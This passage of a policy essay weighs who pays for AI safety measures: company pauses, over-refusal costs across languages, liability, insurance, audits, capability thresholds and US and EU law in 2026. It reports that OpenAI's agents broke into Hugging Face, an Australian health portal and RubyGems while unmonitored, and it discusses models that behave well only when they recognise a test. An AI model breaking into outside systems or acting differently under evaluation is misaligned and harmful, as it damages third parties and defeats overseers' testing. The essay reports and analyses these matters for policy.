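OpenAI could have waited for the institute to finish. Competition may have discouraged it from waiting. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on the day OpenAI said Astra would be available soon, two days before Astra's release. But OpenAI didn't mention rivals in its published reasons, and the dates alone don't show whether competition affected its decision.

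### Did caution pay?

*Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm* describes a hypothetical safety pause in which the company loses perhaps $2 billion of its value each day. When Anthropic announced its real delay on 30 November, its shares rose 15.9%. The company had been on the stock market for less than two weeks, and its value had already fallen from a first-day peak of $2 trillion to around $1.3 trillion. Large swings were therefore normal, and the rise doesn't show that investors reward delay.

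The size of the rise, roughly $200 billion at that valuation, is another reason for doubt. By the earlier estimate, a month's delay would cost even a fast-growing company of about Anthropic's size less than $9 billion over a year. Investors would have had little reason to add $200 billion just because they decided that a six-week delay would cost nothing.

A fairer test would remove the part of the rise that the wider market explains:

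unexplained rise = rise in the company's shares − rise expected from the market that day

If similar companies had gained 10% that day, for example, 5.9 percentage points would be left. Even those might reflect something else in Amodei's essay, which was more than 4,000 words long and also called for new laws.

Critics had questioned the companies' motives before then. Harrison Rolfes, a PitchBook analyst quoted by the Associated Press, thought their calls for caution were meant to win over investors before the companies sold shares to the public, and to shut out smaller competitors. Kokotajlo said the talk of safety was a way to "dissipate and redirect" political pressure for stronger action. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been asking for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed to its training pause.

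Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after its shares began trading, when it had already raised $81 billion. The delay can't have been meant to attract buyers for that share sale, but a listed company still cares about its share price and the rules it will face. A delay can make a model safer even if the company's reasons are selfish.

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI began paying for monitoring it had previously done without. The breach may have convinced the company that the danger was real, or it may have meant that another accident would do more damage to its reputation. Either would make monitoring worth its cost to OpenAI, and its announcements don't show which mattered more.

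The companies themselves also supplied most of the figures, including the length of the pauses and the numbers of staff moved and security issues fixed. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would otherwise have been ready to start pre-training in November. METR has examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff to estimate how fast the company is progressing. It could repeat that work in 2027 to check whether the delay slowed Anthropic down.

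## Who pays now, and which rules would change that?

When Anthropic delays a model, its shareholders pay first because the company gives up sales, and its customers have to keep using an older model. OpenAI's shareholders pay for its new monitoring as long as the company keeps its promise not to bill customers for it. But safety measures already inconvenience customers, who may have to wait while a monitor pauses their work or get no help when a filter blocks a harmless request.

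Taxpayers pay for public testing. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates models from developers that volunteer. A draft bill from June 2026 would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI over three years, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The annual amount is about 30 cents per American, and less than Anthropic alone earned in an average day in the first nine months of 2026.

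### Do all customers pay the same?

Speakers of some languages may lose more from safety training than others. In *Who Pays More for Safety?* (August 2026), Yoon, Park and Ritter tested this in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. They compared each of four openly available models with a copy whose weights had been altered to remove its tendency to refuse. In every language, they asked both versions harmless questions that look harmful, 100 from each of three test sets. GPT-5-mini then judged which answer was more helpful.

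Their measure of the safety cost is how often the judge preferred the altered copy. At 50%, the two versions are equally helpful.

| Model | English | Average of the other five | Difference in points | Difference for answers of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 18% | 37% | +19.3 | +13.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | 28% | 39% | +10.9 | +8.0 |
| Llama 3.3 | 50% | 51% | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3 | 57% | 47% | −10.3 | −5.9 |

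Yoon and colleagues write that speakers of languages other than English consistently fare worse, but their figures show a clear gap in only two of the four models. In those two, the safety-trained version still usually gave the better answer in every language, though its advantage was smaller outside English.

Altering the weights might have damaged the copies more in some languages than in others, so the researchers also compared the two versions on ordinary questions that shouldn't trigger caution. On these, the language gap fell to 6.2 points for Gemma and disappeared for Qwen2.5, so most of the original gap seems to come from how the models handle sensitive-looking questions. On the hardest set, Gemma refused 22% of harmless questions in English and 53% in Vietnamese. On the easier sets, refusals were rare, and the less helpful answers mostly had fewer practical steps or covered less.

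Yoon and colleagues think Qwen3's safety training reduces its helpfulness less for speakers of other languages because the training often doesn't take effect outside English. That explanation is doubtful, because when they tried to jailbreak Qwen3, it gave harmful answers about 7% of the time both in English and on average across the other languages. The explanation fits Llama better. Llama gave harmful answers 8% of the time in English and 16% in Vietnamese, so its Vietnamese users lose protection instead of helpfulness.

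The study needed access to the weights, so it couldn't include commercial models such as ChatGPT and Claude. But their developers could run the same comparison, since they often keep a helpful-only version for testing.

### Who pays when a measure is missing?

OpenAI saved money by not running its monitor on the test that went wrong in July 2026, and Hugging Face suffered the break-in. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) gives METR's estimate that about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part. Hugging Face also had to deal with the attack before it knew who was responsible. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably behind the attack, four days after Hugging Face made it public.

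OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research all investigated the accident. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had also opened an inquiry, which uses public money. It is unclear what the clean-up cost Hugging Face or whether OpenAI paid for any of it. OpenAI had its own costs, including a two-week pause in some training and much wider monitoring afterwards, but these go toward preventing another accident and don't compensate Hugging Face.

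OpenAI's models had also got into an Australian government health portal in June. The portal is used for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Taxpayers pay to secure a public system after a break-in. If the models saw patients' records, those patients also lost some of their privacy, and that loss is hard to price or reverse.

A victim can't seek payment for damage without knowing who caused it. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI did not report another incident, in May, involving RubyGems, a library of shared software. OpenAI has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about the Australian breach. The institute thinks this may be partly because it is unclear which incidents the law covers.

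### Paying for accidents afterwards

Liability makes developers pay for harm after it happens, so they consider more of that harm when they decide on safety measures. Amodei wants any new American law to keep existing liability. In his 30 November essay, which Mowshowitz quotes, he writes that AI companies should be responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that obeying AI regulations should not protect them. He also says that liability isn't enough without regulation. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

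If the victims have to prove fault, then roughly

developer's share of the harm = chance that victims prove fault × share of the harm it can afford

Suppose victims can prove fault half the time. The $50 billion company from the earlier example could pay for a $2 billion accident in full, so it expects to bear 50% of the harm. It could pay for at most 10% of the harm from a $500 billion accident, so it expects to bear only 5%. Liability therefore works best for accidents of moderate size.

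A court also has to decide what reasonable care would have been. OpenAI found that its public safeguards would have stopped the Hugging Face breach, which would help anyone arguing that the company should have used them. A claimant would find it much harder to show that a company should have used a measure nobody had tested on a model that capable.

Insurance turns a possible future loss into a bill that arrives every year. Leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit,

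premium = chance of a claim × average payout

In an invented example, an insurer that expects a 2% chance of a $5 billion claim would charge $100 million. If a monitor halved the chance, the premium would fall to $50 million, and the developer would buy any monitor that cost less than the $50 million it saved. But if the insurer can't tell whether the monitor works on the model in question, it will charge the same with or without it, and the developer loses this reason to buy one. The policy will also have a payout limit, so it does little about the largest accidents.

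### Testing with the power to block

Compulsory testing makes the developer pay before anyone is hurt. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that outside testers examine every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. They would test for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as America's aviation regulator can ground an aircraft. Amodei also wanted protections against political favouritism, because a government could use this power against a company it disliked.

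His November proposal would also let regulators block training and internal use, Mathur reports. That would cover models like the ones that attacked Hugging Face. A test before release would have come too late to stop that attack.

A power to block a model's release depends on good testing. Testers need enough time, and they have to be able to tell a safe model from one that behaves well because it has recognised the test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that would make testing by CAISI compulsory but give CAISI no power to block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

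Suppose five companies each produce a frontier model every two months, for a total of 30 a year, and a team needs six weeks to test one. Two teams would finish about 17 a year, and the companies could release the other 13 untested. Four teams could test them all. Under this framework, the public bears the risk of untested models whenever the agency is short of staff. If developers had to wait for the test to finish before releasing a model, a staff shortage would delay their releases instead, which would give them a good reason to want the agency properly funded.

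### Watching the company instead of the model

An *embedded evaluator* is an outsider who works inside an AI company with much the same access as an employee. Amodei compares this to bank supervision, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the evaluators' proposed tasks, which include checking that the company follows its own safety practices, reporting incidents and examining how it trains its models.

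Much of the work of checking a developer's safeguards is easier than judging whether a model is dangerous. An evaluator can notice that a monitor is switched off without a theory of scheming. The developer mostly gives up staff time and secrecy, and the loss of secrecy seems to matter a good deal. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised employee-like access, but Mowshowitz says they haven't fully delivered it, because even a company with nothing embarrassing to hide has intellectual property to protect.

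*Audits* would take place every six months under the June draft described in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained the most powerful models would have to publish a safety plan and hire licensed auditors to check that they were following it. The auditors would have full access to records, staff and systems, but the company would choose and pay them, which could make them reluctant to report bad news.

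The plan would have to address any foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or a model acting without human oversight. A company that broke the rules could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day for each violation. One violation lasting a year would cost at most $365 million, which is enough to deter a company that would save $200 million a year by leaving off a monitor like OpenAI's. But a company that spends three times as much on running its models would save $600 million, which is more than the maximum penalty.

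An auditor can hold a company only to what its plan says. Mowshowitz worries that companies could game such documents. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law, SB 53, and has another that it uses itself.

### A shared limit on capability

Amodei also proposes *capability thresholds*. If a model crossed one, its developer couldn't continue training or deploy the model unless its safety measures had improved to match. An expert agency would set the thresholds, and Amodei gives no values for them.

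Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had made a similar proposal on 22 November, but as an agreement between developers. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, developers would commit to common limits and not cross one until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

He would base the limits partly on *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of a text. OpenAI tracks its logarithm,

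log-perplexity = average of −ln(p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower number means better prediction. The third column below converts OpenAI's figures back into a typical probability, assuming that the company uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What OpenAI observed |
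|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful chain-of-thought reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Unknown new abilities expected |

A developer can measure perplexity during pre-training, and the result doesn't depend on whether the model behaves well when it notices a test. This is an advantage because Pachocki expects ordinary alignment audits to become less reliable.

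But perplexity would be awkward to write into a rule. Exame points out that OpenAI's figures come from a fixed sample of its own internal code, so another company's figures from different data wouldn't be comparable. Post-training can also make a model much more capable without changing the perplexity measured before it, so a developer could stop just short of the limit and get the remaining ability from reinforcement learning. And nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which value, so the first limit would be partly a guess. Pachocki accepts that perplexity needs to be used with other measurements. He hasn't said where the first limit should be or when it should begin, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

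A common limit burdens the leading company most. The leader reaches it first and has to stop, while a rival four months behind loses nothing until it catches up. A leader that fears losing its place will want the milestone to be easy. The milestone may also be harder to define than the limit, because someone has to be able to tell whether a new kind of monitor works on models that don't exist yet.

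### Sixty to ninety days

Amodei's remaining proposal would make a longer version of Anthropic's 14-day wait compulsory. A company that finished a model much more capable than its last would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it for research on future frontier models, with the same exception for safety work. An agency could extend the wait.

As with any delay in internal use, the developer loses research time. If the model multiplies its researchers' speed by m,

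time lost = length of the wait × (m − 1) / m

| Speed with the new model | 14 days (Anthropic's trial) | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 3 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 4 times | 11 days | 45 days | 68 days |

So the rule becomes burdensome as models take over more of the research, which is when its supporters most want it. The formula also shows how much a company would gain by breaking the rule.

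This proposal relies least on safety tests, because the wait applies whether or not anyone finds a fault. Evaluators would still have to decide whether a model is "much more capable" than the last. A company that released many small updates might never trigger the rule, unless each update were compared with the last model that had completed a wait. Evaluators would also need records of what staff used the model for, and some work is hard to classify. For example, a better way to find errors in training code helps both safety research and capability research.

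### What the law required in December 2026

American states had gone furthest with disclosure. Amodei describes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as transparency laws that require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, though developers had to register from November 2026, according to WXXI News' *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026). Disclosure costs a developer little and leaves most of the cost of an accident with whoever bore it before, but it gives courts, insurers and customers evidence they would otherwise lack.

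The European Union has stronger powers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, test them against attack, secure them and report serious incidents. Under Article 93 of the Act as adopted in 2024, the European Commission can demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $33 billion could be fined up to about $1 billion, nearly three times the maximum for a full year of one violation under the American draft.

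The United States had no comparable federal law. On 29 September, Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so companies won't be fined for breaking it, though they may be embarrassed.

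The main bill before Congress was the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the June draft. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that it would require severe-risk plans, incident reports and reviews by independent organisations. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December. The June draft would also have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop models, and put the federal government in charge of what the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois cover. Unions and campaigners objected to losing the state laws. In the Senate, Marsha Blackburn's draft would override state laws only where they conflict with it. The audits in her draft check for political bias, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. They would therefore show little about whether a model was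 dangerous.

The Democrats' victory in the November elections improved the chances of a stronger law, but perhaps not by enough to overcome a veto from Trump, who opposes binding rules. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, counts 56 Democratic senators and at least 250 Democratic representatives in the new Congress. Even if every Democrat voted to override, 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives would have to join them. Wiblin suggests attaching money for the federal testing centre to spending bills that a president can't easily veto. Congress could also hold hearings and ask company staff under oath whether they had left any embarrassing safety results unpublished.

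### Would the rules protect the companies that ask for them?

Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, thinks many people in AI companies sincerely believe what they say about safety, but he warns in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* against letting the companies form a "safety cartel". OpenAI and Anthropic face cheaper competitors, many of them Chinese, whose models anyone can download and run. Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, finds it suspicious that American companies are calling for a slower pace just as these models undercut them.

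Fixed costs take a larger share of a small company's revenue. A $10 million audit takes 2% of revenue at a company that earns $500 million, and 0.02% at one that earns $50 billion. Amodei would regulate only frontier companies, and the June draft exempts any company below the $500 million line. That protects start-ups, though a company just above the line would still spend a far larger share of its revenue than its largest rivals. Von Thun prefers the European approach, in which public bodies set the standards companies must meet, and would add competition rules that make it easier for customers to switch.

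A voluntary agreement between the leading companies could also violate American antitrust law, which forbids competitors to restrain trade. Courts usually apply a "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's purpose against its effect on competition. *The “Safety” Cartel*, in the newsletter aicentral, explains that a shared limit on how capable models may be could fail that test even if everyone involved was sincere. In December 2024 the government withdrew its guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and by July 2026 it had not replaced them.

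Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Congress could exempt safety agreements, or an agency could set the limit itself, so companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal. Pachocki's plan is therefore more exposed to an antitrust challenge than Amodei's thresholds. Sharing test methods is probably legally safer than agreeing to hold back a product, because it does less to limit what customers can buy.

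### Will foreign rivals follow?

Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to twelve months. A Mozilla report cited by Tom's Hardware estimated that the best openly available models were about four months behind the leading closed American ones. If American companies built two new generations a year, waited 90 days each time, and would otherwise have done research twice as fast during each wait, they would lose 45 days per generation, or about three months a year. A six-month lead would then last two years if Chinese companies kept to their present pace.

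Amodei would protect America's lead with tighter controls on chip exports and on Chinese companies' remote use of foreign data centres. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is already large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Better security might matter more than either. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that China is already stealing the weights of American models, and a country that can copy the newest model is hardly behind. In that case, requiring a company to secure its weights before it trains a stronger model would slow its rivals as well as the company.

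### Are the proposals too weak?

Some critics say Amodei's plan would slow AI progress too little. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI says its waiting periods are too short and nothing in it would stop progress from speeding up dramatically. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* covers this and other objections.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI likes many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He says the only federal bill it has supported was an industry draft in October that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if the model posed an imminent catastrophic danger. Amodei has since written that passing as much of his plan as possible will be one of his top priorities. As a test, Bullock suggests writing the strong bill that Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic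 supports it.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project raise a more basic objection: regulators can't approve models one by one, they argue, because nobody knows how to reliably determine how dangerous a model will be. A weak test could lead regulators to approve dangerous models. That risk would be smaller if developers had to prove their models safe and inconclusive tests counted as failures. But companies would then press regulators to accept weaker evidence, since a strict regulator might approve nothing for years.

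The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go further. It would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules exist. The permanent ban would be hard to enforce because someone would have to decide before training whether a model would cross that line. A pause would be easier to enforce if it applied to any training run above a fixed amount of computing power, which inspectors can estimate without testing a model. But it would also stop work on models that would have turned out to be safe, and everyone who would have used them would lose the benefits.
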